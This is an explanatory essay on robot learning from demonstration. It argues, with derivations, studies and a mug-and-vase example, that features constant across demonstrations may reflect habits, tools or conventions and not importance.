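# Why consistency across demonstrations does not imply importance: habits, tools, conventions and shared quirks

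## Learning what matters from several demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task while sensors record it, and software turns the recordings into a skill that a machine can repeat on its own. Most of the research comes from robotics, where the method is also called programming by demonstration or imitation learning. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) traces the method's early appeal to factories at the beginning of the 1980s, when programming a robot by hand was tedious and costly. Someone steered the robot's arm through the job, and the robot stored the positions and forces along the way and rebuilt the movement from them.

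A robot that copies a single movement succeeds only while nothing around it changes. If the part is a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it. Researchers therefore moved from copying single movements to generalising across sets of them, which meant the software had to separate the details worth reproducing from those it could drop. A common solution is to treat whatever people do every time as important and whatever varies between performances as optional. This works often enough to be useful, but it fails when people do something the same way every time for a reason unrelated to their goal.

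A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task by a person, from which a machine is to learn. Calinon's *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* describes the main ways of making one. The person can do the task with their own hands while cameras or body-worn sensors track them. They can also move the robot's arm through the task by hand while the arm's own sensors record the movement. This keeps the movement within the robot's abilities, but the person can control only a few joints at once. Or they can steer the robot from a distance with a joystick or a wearable frame.

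### What one demonstration leaves open

In *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, Breazeal and Scassellati imagine a man teaching a robot to open a glass jar. He puts the jar on a table near the robot, rubs his hands together, grips the jar and the lid, and starts to unscrew. Halfway through, he stops to wipe his brow and glances at the robot to check on it. Then he finishes. The twisting is part of the task, the glance is part of the teaching, and the brow-wiping is part of neither. Anyone who has opened a jar makes these distinctions without noticing, but the recording is one unlabeled stream of movement, in which the hand-rubbing comes before the opening just as the grip does. The goal is uncertain too, and Breazeal and Scassellati ask whether the robot would succeed if it pulled the lid off or smashed the jar.

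The same uncertainty can be quantified when a learner has to choose among possible aims. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a robot arm that carries a coffee mug across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. It described each movement by five aspects, including the distance to the laptop and the orientation of the mug. A simulated user could want more of each aspect, want less of it, or not care. This gives 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who cares about nothing. Suppose the arm takes one curved path round the laptop. That path fits a user who wants the mug kept away from the laptop, one who wants it close to the person, one who wants both, and one who just likes curves.

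A robot can learn a new task from a single demonstration when it has already compared performances of other tasks. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-armed robot that learns a manipulation skill from one video of a person, in 29 seconds on average, and then succeeds in 62% of its attempts. The system had already trained on 193,462 robot trajectories from 229 other tasks and on 5,847 human videos. In training, it used one performance of a task as a guide for predicting another performance of the same task, which gave it a lot of practice at telling which details carry over between performances.

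Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, supplied the missing knowledge by having their software assume that an object's physical constraints carry over to new situations and the exact path of the hand does not. A drawer slides along its rails no matter how far or how fast somebody pulled it in the recording, so the software keeps the sliding and discards the path. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven real tasks with objects such as locks, latches and drawers. But Li and Brock found that one demonstration often contains too little information, because people who know a task well touch as little as they need to, and their recordings show few of the forces that would reveal a hinge or a rail. The robot had to probe for itself, and people had to correct it when it failed. A mug in mid-air touches nothing, so this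 assumption would help little in deciding how far to keep the mug from a vase.

### The question of "what to imitate"

Roboticists call the general problem "what to imitate". Nehaniv and Dautenhahn count it among the five big problems in the study of social learning, in animals as well as machines, because an observer could try to match many aspects of any behaviour. Researchers usually pair it with "how to imitate", the problem of reproducing the chosen aspects with a different body.

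An early experiment shows the appeal of comparing demonstrations to find out what matters. Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004), in *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, had a person move coloured boxes on a table in front of a humanoid robot. In one series the person always moved the same box, in any direction and with either hand. In another the person moved all of the boxes, but always in the same direction. Each series had five repetitions, so that the feature of interest would stand out. The software counted how often each box, direction and hand appeared, and the robot then reproduced only what had stayed fixed. After watching boxes go from left to right, it pushed any of the boxes along that line. The experimenters stated their assumption that the relevant features are the ones that appear most often. They did not set out to test it, and it was bound to hold in their experiment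 because they had designed each series around one fixed feature.

By 2008 the premise had become standard. In their handbook chapter, Billard and colleagues wrote that the essential components of a task should be "those that remain unchanged across the various demonstrations".

Calinon, Guenter and Billard, in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, applied the idea to continuous movement. They taught a small humanoid to move the white queen on a chessboard two squares forward. The robot's hand started from different places, so the recorded paths varied widely on the way to the queen, but they converged where the hand grasped the piece and pushed it between its neighbours. The software treated the movement as needing to be exact where the paths converged, and allowed more variation in the approach. In an example of Calinon's, dropping a sugar cube into a cup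 takes more precision than dropping a bouillon cube into a pot, so one would expect the recorded hand positions to vary less over the cup.

In the chess lesson, though, an expert user gave the robot between four and seven demonstrations of each task. Calinon and colleagues warn that the number needed depends on who is teaching. An expert shows as much of the variation the task allows as possible, while a naive user may do the task the same way several times. The approach to the queen would then look as exact as the grasp, and the software would have no basis for allowing more variation in it.

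People change how they act when they know they are teaching. In the experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, some participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous, just to do the task, while others had to show someone else how to do it. Those who were showing took routes that revealed more about which colours were safe, and a standard learning program recovered the underlying rewards better from their routes. But these participants knew exactly what they had to reveal, and a teacher can't deliberately vary a habit they haven't noticed.

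### Features, weights and pools

Software compares demonstrations by their features, which are measurable aspects such as how far a mug tilts or how fast a hand moves. A camera records far more than any task needs, so the software uses a short list of features instead. Someone has to write that list by hand or train another program to produce it, and the software cannot learn that something matters if it isn't on the list.

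A feature is essential if its value affects how well the demonstrator achieves their aims, and incidental otherwise. This distinction depends on what the demonstrator wants, but a recording contains only what they did. An incidental feature can therefore be the same in every demonstration, and an essential one can vary if the demonstrator is clumsy or distracted.

The variance of a feature measures how widely its values scatter around their average across demonstrations, and it is low when everybody does nearly the same thing. A reward weight is the number that a learner assigns to a feature to represent how much the demonstrator cares about it. In the mug task of Hwang and colleagues, a weight of zero on distance to the laptop means that the user is indifferent to the laptop, and a negative weight means that the user wants the mug kept away from it. Once a learner has its weights, it can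 score movements that nobody has demonstrated and choose the best, so an error in a weight carries over into every new situation. A learner can infer that a feature with low variance is important and give it a large weight, using the algebra described next.

A learner's demonstrator pool is the set of people whose demonstrations it receives. The pool can be very small even when there are many demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 sets of preferences, from just two experts. Anything both experts happened to do the same way would appear throughout the data.

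### The mug and the vase

Suppose several people use a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a full mug of coffee past a vase and set it down on a table. One of them records most of the demonstrations. The software logs six features.

| Feature | Across the demonstrations | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mug tilt | Nearly constant | A full mug spills when it tips |
| Side offset from the vase | Nearly constant | Habit of the person who recorded most of the demonstrations |
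| Speed | Nearly constant | The controller moves the arm at one speed |
| Handle direction | Nearly constant | A serving convention: the handle faces the drinker |
| Pause before setting down | Nearly constant | Everybody copied the same training video |
| Path height | Varies widely | Nobody minds, and nothing restricts it |

The person who habitually steers around the vase leaves much more room than its safety requires, and would willingly pass closer if asked. The controller has only one speed, which is gentle, but carrying the mug somewhat faster or slower would keep the coffee in just as well. The person in the training video paused before setting the mug down for no reason that anyone remembers. Five of the six features hardly change, but of those five only tilt affects whether the coffee spills. Path height, the sixth, does vary and doesn't affect spilling either, so in its case variance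 is a correct guide to importance.

The example is invented, but laboratories run similar experiments. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table, past a laptop and a person. They measured how upright the mug stayed and how close it came to the laptop and the person.

A feature can be important in different senses. A person may value it for itself, as someone might who enjoys watching a mug travel low and level. It may be necessary for the result, as keeping the mug upright is, because coffee runs out of a tipped mug. Or it may be necessary because other people expect it. Nothing spills if the handle points away from the drinker, but a guest used to the other arrangement may find the service careless, so a host who wants the guest to feel welcome has a reason to turn the mug. Breazeal and Scassellati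 point out that children learn the social conventions of their culture partly by imitation, so a learner that ignored everything without a physical purpose would miss some things people want it to learn. Handle direction is incidental if the demonstrators only want to avoid spills but essential if they also want to please the guest, and the recordings are identical in both cases. A reward weight is a single number and does not distinguish between these reasons.

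Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite mistake, in which a learner dismisses something important because it varied. Merker and colleagues found signs that this can easily happen. They told all twelve participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from both the laptop and the person, and reminded them before each round. In some rounds the robot also named one feature it was unsure about, and participants then handled the other features less consistently, although their instructions had not changed. Twelve people are few, but the result is what one would expect when people have several things to keep in mind, and it means that variance depends on attention as well as on aims.

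The mug poses the reverse problem. *CIVIL* (2025), a method for teaching robot arms from camera images, assumes that people act only on features relevant to the task. If that were true of the people using the joystick, little variation in a feature would be good evidence that it served a purpose. But their actions also reflect a habit, a custom, a half-remembered video and a controller that doesn't let them set the speed. A learner given only their recordings gets five features that barely vary and one that does. How much can it learn from that constancy alone about which of the five to keep?

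## How a learner turns low variance into importance

Inferring importance from low variance has a basis in the study of human movement. People who repeat a task rarely move in exactly the same way twice, yet they reliably get the result they want. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) proposes that, because people can't predict exactly what their muscles will do, the best strategy is to let a movement vary wherever the variation doesn't affect the task. In variance-based inference, a robot learner reverses this reasoning. It measures how much each feature varied and infers that people cared most about the features that varied least.

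### Correcting only the errors that matter

Todorov and Jordan argue in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that a good motor controller corrects only errors that interfere with the task. Correcting other errors takes effort without helping the task, and it can introduce new errors because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command.

Todorov and Jordan make this exact with the cost-to-go, which is the total cost a person can expect between now and the end of the task if they act as well as possible from here on. If a hand drifts slightly off its average path without changing the cost-to-go, they count the drift as redundant. They then show, for a broad class of systems, that the best possible controller's correction depends on the same quantities as the change in cost-to-go. The controller doesn't correct a redundant drift, but it resists one that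 raises the cost-to-go.

In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, wherever that was. Over many runs, the points always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied a lot. In another version, the midpoint between them had to land on a fixed mark, and the midpoint then held steady while the gap between the points varied. In a third simulation, a point traced an S-shaped curve through two intermediate targets. The paths bunched at the targets and spread out between them, and they bunched more tightly when a target was smaller, so someone who saw only the paths could have guessed where the targets were.

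That guess is variance-based inference, and in these simulations it would have been right. But Todorov and Jordan make their prediction on the condition that noise disturbs the system in all directions. An unimportant feature varies only if something disturbs it. The controller in the mug example moves the arm at one speed, so nothing disturbs the speed, and it stays constant whether or not anyone would have corrected a change.

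### From recordings to stiffness

Robotics software has to extract the same pattern from a few uneven recordings. Calinon and Billard describe a typical procedure in *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints*. People perform a task at different speeds, so the software first stretches and compresses the recordings in time until matching moments line up. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a handful of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a centre and a covariance matrix, which records how widely the data scatter in each direction and how the directions vary together. The software uses the clouds to compute an average position and a covariance for every moment of the task. The result resembles a tube through space that is narrower where the demonstrations agreed more closely.

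The learner next treats low variance as a sign of importance. In *On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard taught a humanoid robot to move a chess piece and to bring a piece of sugar to its mouth, with five demonstrations of each. To choose a new movement, their software scored candidates by their distance from the average path, weighted by the inverse of the covariance. In one dimension, this means squaring the error and dividing by the variance. Straying by a centimetre is therefore penalised heavily where the demonstrations stayed within a few millimetres of each other, and lightly where they varied widely. In the sugar task, the paths were tightest at the start, where the hand took the sugar, and at the end, where it reached the mouth. A person would want the robot to be careful at both points.

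The variance across demonstrations can also set how firmly a robot holds its course. A robot arm can behave as if a spring were pulling it towards its path, and a stiffer spring allows smaller errors. In *Approaches for Learning Human-like Motor Skills which Require Variable Stiffness During Execution*, Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell made the stiffness in each direction depend on the inverse of the variance in that direction. They gave an arm six demonstrations of ironing. The iron's height hardly varied, because the iron has to stay on the cloth, but its route across the table varied more. The software therefore made the arm stiff vertically and soft horizontally. In simulation, a sideways push moved the arm further than an equal vertical push.

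An experiment in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval* (Calinon, 2015) is similar to the example of the mug and the vase. A person moved the arms of a Baxter robot to show it how to hold a cup level in one hand and a sugar cube above the cup in the other. When someone later pushed the arms, the robot gave way as long as the push didn't conflict with either task. Calinon presents this as minimal intervention in a machine. He also calls the method a rudimentary form of inverse optimal control, which means inferring from someone's behaviour what they were trying to minimise. It is rudimentary because the objective can only be a weighted sum of squared errors, but this restriction also lets the software solve the problem directly, without a long search.

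Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to conflicts between tasks in *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*. They used the variability in demonstrations to teach a humanoid which hand to prioritize when it couldn't fully reach both hands' targets at once.

### Deriving the weight

These methods measure importance by the inverse of the variance. The justification is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, model of human choice, in which people choose a behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Better behaviours are then more likely, but no behaviour is impossible.

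Let x be the value of one feature, such as the tilt of the mug, and let m be the value the demonstrator prefers. Suppose the reward drops with the square of the distance from m, so that the reward is −w(x − m)². Here w is the reward weight. A second number, b, describes how reliably the person attends to it. The model then gives

P(x) ∝ exp(−b·w·(x − m)²)

This is a bell curve. Any bell curve with mean m and variance σ² has the form

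P(x) ∝ exp(−(x − m)² / (2σ²))

The two expressions describe the same curve only if the numbers in front of (x − m)² agree, so

b·w = 1/(2σ²), or equivalently σ² = 1/(2·b·w)

Doubling the product b·w halves the variance. If b equals 1, the weight is half the inverse of the variance, which matches the robotics methods apart from the constant factor.

The recordings determine only the product of w and b. A product of 50 could come from a person with w = 50 and b = 1, who cares a great deal and is moderately careful, or from one with w = 5 and b = 10, who cares a tenth as much but is very careful. Software that reports a value for w must have assumed a value for b. As Merker and colleagues point out, classic versions of the model use a single b for every feature. This assumption is useful because b then cancels out of any comparison, so the ratio between two weights equals the inverse ratio of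 the variances. The assumption fails when a person attends closely to one feature and barely thinks about another.

A small number of demonstrations also leaves the variance uncertain. Suppose the variance measured from ten independent demonstrations with bell-shaped scatter implies a product of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the true product then runs from 15 to about 106. With five demonstrations, as in the chess and sugar lessons, it runs from 6 to about 139. More demonstrations would narrow the range, but they still wouldn't separate b from w.

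### Units and free movement

Under this formula, the weight also depends on the units. Suppose the side offset from the vase has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2 centimetres. The variance is 4 and the product is 0.125. In millimetres, the standard deviation is 20, the variance is 400 and the product is 0.00125, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A tilt with a standard deviation of 2 degrees also has a product of 0.125, but that gives no reason to think people care equally about 2 degrees of tilt and 2 centimetres of offset.

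One solution is to convert different kinds of measurement into the same unit. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a system that learns from demonstrations how precisely a robot needs to handle objects and then grades other performances. To compare rotations with shifts in position, SPECTRA picks six points on an object's surface and calculates how far, in metres, a given rotation or shift would move them on average.

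Even when features share a unit, a small spread doesn't necessarily mean tight control, because some features have little room to vary. It is more informative to compare a feature's observed spread with its free spread, which is how much it would vary if people did the same job without caring about that feature. Dividing the observed standard deviation by the free one gives a ratio without units. A ratio of 1 means the feature varied as much as it would if people ignored it, and a ratio of 0.1 means it varied a tenth as much. Demonstrations don't contain the free spread, so someone has to simulate it, measure it separately or guess.

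### The mug's six weights

In the mug example, suppose the engineers have good estimates of the free spread and set b to 1 for all six features. Squaring each ratio gives the variance in free-movement units, and the formula converts that variance into a weight.

| Feature | Observed spread ÷ free spread | Weight, 1/(2 × ratio²) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug tilt | 0.1 | 50 |
| Side offset from the vase | 0.1 | 50 |
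| Handle direction | 0.1 | 50 |
| Pause before setting down | 0.1 | 50 |
| Path height | 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Speed | 0 | unbounded |

The learner weights tilt and height correctly. It gives tilt 64 times the weight of height, so it will carry the mug higher or lower to keep it level. But it gives the same weight, 50, to one person's habit of steering wide of the vase, the serving convention, and the pause everybody copied from the training video.

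A slightly better formula changes little. A feature with a ratio of 1 should have a weight of 0, since nobody has shown any sign of controlling it. The formula in the table gives it 0.5 because it counts all of the narrowness as the demonstrator's control, including whatever free movement would have produced anyway. If free movement is also bell-shaped, subtracting its share gives a weight of (1/ratio² − 1)/2. Height then drops to about 0.3 and the four features at 50 drop to 49.5, so the habit, the convention and the copied pause still tie with the tilt.

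The mistake shows up when the robot can't match every weighted feature at once. Suppose the job moves to a narrower table, where the arm can keep its usual distance from the vase only by stretching so far that its wrist tips the mug. The demonstrators would simply move closer to the vase. The robot weights tilt and distance equally, so it splits the error between them and tips the mug part of the way. Todorov and Jordan prove more generally that when weight moves from one part of a cost function to the others, the best controller for the new weights can't do better on the part that lost weight, and usually does worse. A large weight on any incidental feature can therefore make the robot worse at keeping the coffee in the mug.

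Speed causes a different problem because its variance is zero. The formula divides by zero, so the weight has no upper limit. Real systems have to work around this. Genua and colleagues never let a spread fall below 3 millimetres in their calculations. Kormushev and colleagues rescale their results to fit between a minimum and a maximum stiffness, which the user chooses to suit the robot's hardware. Both methods produce usable numbers, but for a feature that never varies, the number comes from the engineers' choice of limit rather than from the demonstrators.

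The rescaling can have an odd side effect if one feature is far more constant than the rest. It gives the most constant direction the maximum stiffness and the least constant the minimum, and places the others between them in proportion to their inverse variances. Kormushev and colleagues applied it only to the position of the hand. If it were applied to the mug's features, and a little sensor noise gave speed a ratio of 0.001, the inverse variances would be a million for speed, 100 for tilt and about 1.6 for height. Tilt would then land about one ten-thousandth of the way up the stiffness scale. The robot would control its speed tightly but leave the mug almost as free to tip as to rise.

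In *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations*, Pais Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues describe a refinement that would rule out the constant speed. They taught a robot arm to grate vegetables and to take a battery out of a charging stand. Their rule counts a variable as significant only if it changes a good deal within each demonstration and changes in the same way every time. The software measures this by subtracting the variance across demonstrations from the variance within a short window of time. The force on a grater rises and falls in a regular pattern with each stroke, so it scores highly. A speed that never changes scores close to zero, but so does the tilt of a mug that people keep level from start to finish. For the mug task, the rule would therefore discard the one feature that prevents spills and keep the sideways swing around the vase,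 which follows the same pattern every time.

### When attention differs between features

Merker and colleagues address the problem of the single b by giving each feature its own attention value, so that b multiplies w separately for tilt, distance to the laptop and so on. When b is close to zero for a feature, every value of w fits the recordings equally well, and a wide spread could mean either that the person didn't care about that feature or that they weren't paying attention to it.

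In this model, more distance from the laptop is always better, so careful demonstrations cluster near the best available value rather than around a preferred value in the middle. The formula for the variance changes, but it still contains attention and caring only as a product.

Their method first measures the variance of each feature over an initial set of demonstrations, ten in the simulated experiments. To judge whether each variance was high or low for that feature, Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for every possible combination of features, who cared about those features and ignored the rest, and recorded 20 demonstrations from each. They then drew 500 random groups of ten from these and calculated the variance in each group. This gave them two reference distributions of variance per feature, one for when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when the demonstrator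 doesn't. The second is the free spread from the mug example, estimated by simulation with its uncertainty included.

The software compares the real variances with the references and picks the set of features that the demonstrator most probably neglected. In a harder version of the experiment, the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions, and a language model, GPT-5.2, first judged whether each feature was relevant. It was told to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. The software left the rejected features out of the comparison, so a varying distance to the fork didn't prompt a pointless question.

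The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations that focus on it. When the software combines the two sets, it assumes the person paid close attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones. For every other feature, it assumes the reverse. So if the person was careless about the laptop in the first round, the software doesn't treat that as strong evidence that they are indifferent to it.

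In simulation, this method recovered the intended reward faster than asking about features at random, usually within five extra demonstrations. The simulated people behaved exactly as the equation assumes, so the result shows only that the method works for people who behave that way. There was less room for improvement when the simulated person ignored the cup's height above the table. Attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low anyway, so the robot did well from the start.

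The study with twelve real people had a more complicated outcome. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two features, the distance to a person and the distance to a laptop. In one condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed the task using what it had learned so far, which Merker and colleagues call a rollout. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, always correctly.

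| Condition | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Robot names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Robot asks without guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot performs a rollout first | −0.016 |

The new demonstrations helped only when the robot had named the feature, and the gain was small and depended on the attention values. When the software treated the same demonstrations as equally informative about every feature, the change was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. The differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant when the software applied the special attention values in all of them. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the software which feature each demonstration was about. It is less clear whether people also gave better demonstrations.

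Participants were much less consistent in the features that the robot didn't mention. When it asked about the distance to the person, the spread in participants' distance from the laptop was 3.36 times as large as in the unguided condition, and the spread in how upright they held the mug was 1.85 times as large. A learner following the variance rule would conclude that participants had stopped caring much about the laptop, when they were only following a request to concentrate on whatever the robot didn't understand.

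When the robot asked about distance from the person, participants became less consistent on that feature despite the extra attention, and the spread grew from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues suggest that some participants took the request to mean keeping a safe working distance, while others took it to mean staying as far away as they could. In the formula's terms, they were all attending closely but had different values of m. A group that disagrees about the best value can therefore show as much spread as a group that doesn't care about the feature.

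For the mug and the vase, the more serious limitation is that the method looks for neglected features only among those that vary. The language model would almost certainly keep the distance from the vase as a relevant feature, since ignoring it is likely to cause an accident. But the distance hardly varies, so the software would treat it as something the demonstrators had attended to, and the robot would never ask about it. The filter might reject the pause and the handle direction, since ignoring either is unlikely to cause an accident. That would be right for the pause, but wrong for the handle if the hosts want their guest to feel welcome. A robot could also ask about features that never change, but it couldn't use the variance to choose which ones.

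### Where the rule works

The rule works well when the unimportant features vary. Genua and colleagues used a script to generate 30 successful demonstrations of each of seven simulated tasks, including putting a peg in a hole and closing a drawer. The script randomised the objects' starting positions and deliberately varied the motions through open space, while preserving critical steps such as grasping and insertion. SPECTRA identified the constraints with 94% accuracy. Its scores for new performances correlated at 0.81 with human judgements of quality, or 0.61 among successful performances alone. Consistency was good evidence of importance here because the script introduced no human habits and varied the free parts of each movement. With human demonstrators, that variety has to be created deliberately or arise by chance.

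Young children use similar evidence. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone who wipes their hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. A child who sees this once might think the wiping is necessary. After watching a few more times, the child may notice that the person always turns the lid anticlockwise but only sometimes wipes their hands, and so leave out the wiping.

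To test this, an experimenter showed 81 preschool children a toy that played music after certain actions. She told them she didn't know how it worked, then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. One group of 27 saw the same three actions come before the music each time. In that group, 20 children copied all three actions and only one did just the last two. Another 27 saw the same last two actions come before the music each time, while the first action varied. In this group, 10 children copied a full sequence, and 7 did only the last two actions, which nobody had shown them on their own. Some of the children had inferred from the variation in the first action that they could skip it.

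In the first group, the first action was present every time the music played, and most of the children kept it, although Buchsbaum and colleagues note that it may have been superfluous there too. Their statistical model of a child weighing up possible causes fitted the results best when it assumed that adults don't usually perform unnecessary actions. A robot learner makes much the same assumption when it treats the mug's constant distance from the vase as deliberate.

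The children had an advantage over the robot because they also saw failures. Both groups watched two sequences that ended in the right final action but produced no music. A third group of 27 saw the same actions as the second, but the music played every time. None of them did just the last two actions, and 8 did only the last one. Changing only the outcomes changed what the children copied. When every mug arrives safely in a set of recordings, the learner has no failures to compare with the successes and has to rely on what people did.

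What learners copy also depends on who is demonstrating. Buchsbaum and colleagues repeated the second group's lesson with 27 more children, but this time the experimenter said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. The first action varied as before. Fourteen children copied a full sequence and none did the shorter one. They apparently reasoned that someone who knew the toy would not have used three actions if two were enough. People who record demonstrations for a robot usually know the task and mean to teach it, so a learner that made the same assumption as these children would have even more reason to keep the pause.

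## Why constant behaviour has more than one explanation

The variance rule works well when unimportant features vary. But habits, tools and customs can hold many of them constant, and then a feature's constancy is weak evidence that it matters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weaker that evidence can be.

### How much low variance proves

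Suppose an engineer gives the software a long list of features to log, and one in five of them matters. Before anyone looks at the recordings, the probability that a given feature matters is 0.2. Suppose also that a feature that matters has a 0.9 chance of showing low variance, since demonstrators are sometimes clumsy. Let q be the chance that an unimportant feature shows low variance anyway. Then

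P(matters | low variance) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

If unimportant features are rarely constant and q is 0.05, the probability that a constant feature is important is 0.82, and the learner is right to take the feature seriously. If q is 0.5, the probability is 0.31, even though the recordings could be identical in both cases.

The probability that a feature that barely varies is important drops to one half when q reaches 0.225. Above that, the feature is more likely to be unimportant. In the mug example, if the demonstrators only want to avoid spills, five of the six features don't matter, and four of those five hardly change, so q is 0.8. The probability is then 0.22, which means the learner has learned almost nothing from the low variance.

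Engineers can't estimate q from the recordings alone, because the recordings don't show which features are unimportant. They could estimate it by asking demonstrators of other tasks what they cared about, but the estimate would hold only for similar people, tools and customs.

Collecting more demonstrations lowers q only where q reflects chance. An unimportant feature may stay constant by chance in three demonstrations but is unlikely to do so in thirty, whereas a habit can keep it constant in all thirty. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* states the general rule that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability. As long as she keeps carrying the same mug past the same vase, this rule applies to the theory that she steers wide because she cares about the vase and the theory that she does so out of habit.

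### Where a constant value comes from

The possible causes are easier to separate if each recorded value is written as a sum:

x = v + c + t + h + e

In this sum, v is the value the task calls for, c is a constant shared by the whole demonstrator pool, such as a serving convention or a pause copied from a video, t is the effect of the tool, h is the effect of the person's own habit, and e is the noise that differs between recordings. If the task calls for no particular value, v can stand for the middle of the range people would otherwise use. The sum is a simplification, because some tools override people's choices. With a one-speed controller, t is whatever brings the total to that speed, and the controller removes the effects of habit and noise.

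Only the parts that change contribute to the variance. When one person repeats the task, only the noise changes. When several people do it, their habits differ too. The other three terms are the same in every recording, so they affect only the average. If the average offset from the vase is 30 centimetres, the task might require all 30, or it might require 10 and a local custom might add the other 20.

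| Comparison | What it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One person repeats the task | Noise | Personal habit, tool constant, pool-wide constant |
| More people from the same pool use the same tool | Personal habits | Tool constant, pool-wide constant |
| The same people use a different tool | Tool constant | Pool-wide constant |
| A different pool uses the same tool | Pool-wide constant | Tool constant |

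A comparison can test a possible cause of constant behaviour only if it changes that cause. Switching to a second controller with the same fixed speed won't show whether the controller determines the speed, and a second group that learned from the same video will pause just as the first group did. Experimenters can also use a crossed design, which varies both people and tools, to separate more of the causes at once.

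The side offset shows how much it can matter whose recordings are compared. Suppose the offset would have a spread of 10 centimetres if people ignored it. The person who recorded most of the demonstrations varies by only 1 centimetre between recordings, but different people's usual offsets have a spread of 9 centimetres. If nearly all the recordings come from that one person, the ratio of the observed spread to the 10-centimetre free spread is about 0.1, and the weight, 1/(2 × ratio²), is about 50.

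Now suppose many people each record a few demonstrations. Variances from independent causes add, so the total variance is 1² + 9², or 82 square centimetres, compared with 100 for free movement. The squared ratio is 0.82, and the weight falls to about 0.6. The more careful formula, which subtracts the share due to free movement, gives only about 0.1.

How evenly people share the recording also matters, because a dataset can list ten demonstrators and still mostly reflect the habits of one. If ten people contribute equally, the expected variance is about 74 square centimetres, which gives a weight of about 0.7. If one of the ten makes nine-tenths of the recordings, the expected variance is only about 16 and the weight is about 3.

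The larger group corrects only the offset. The tilt, the handle direction and the pause keep their weights of 50, and the speed still doesn't vary. The calculation also assumes that each person's habit is independent of the others'. If people learned from one another to steer wide, their errors are correlated, and the part they share belongs in c.

A habit can mislead software even when it is as efficient as the alternatives. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a simulated traveller on a grid who always takes the same one of several equally short routes. Software designed on the assumption that the traveller would use all the shortest routes equally could fail to work out the destination, because the favoured routes to two different goals began with the same steps. Learning the traveller's usual routes from ten examples per goal solved the problem by making the habit useful evidence of the destination.

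### More data and the wrong answer

If the same person keeps recording demonstrations, the estimate of 50 becomes more precise without getting any closer to 0.6. The 95% confidence interval, which was wide with ten demonstrations, narrows to between 37 and 65 with 100, and to between 46 and 54 with 1,000. With 1,000 demonstrations, the software can also estimate the person's average offset to within a millimetre, although the next person's will probably differ by several centimetres. These intervals correctly describe how one person behaves, but they don't measure how much people care about the distance from the vase.

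Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mathematically separate the two kinds of error in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behaviour. They consider an expert who performs in several settings with different physical rules, and they bound how badly a robot could do in a new setting using the reward inferred from the expert. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that made no difference to the expert's behaviour in any of those settings, and more demonstrations in the same settings don't reduce it.

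In one simulation by Villin and colleagues, each learner received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new settings. The worst-case loss was about 0.18 for a learner whose demonstrations all came from one setting, and about 0.03 for one that chose among ten different settings. These results assume that the expert behaves according to the model, and they show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far a real expert falls short of this.

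In some cases an observer can't even tell from the data that a bias exists. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine a person who repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice succeeds, and gradually favours the ones that seem to work. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose the person notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 40% and 80% of the time will then seem to succeed 70% and 90% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeeded at those higher rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two people apart from any number of choices alone, so an observer that starts out assigning a 30% probability to bias will still assign 30% after a million choices.

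They also find a way to detect confirmation bias. Someone with this bias discounts an option's failures more heavily the more they already believe in it. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while the biased person is likely to keep choosing it. This intervention can fail to reveal a fixed misperception like the one in the first example, so the right test depends on the kind of bias.

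*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of people still implies a well-defined reward. That reward may not be the one the person was pursuing, and the learner won't necessarily produce an error message.

### Habit and preference in their purest forms

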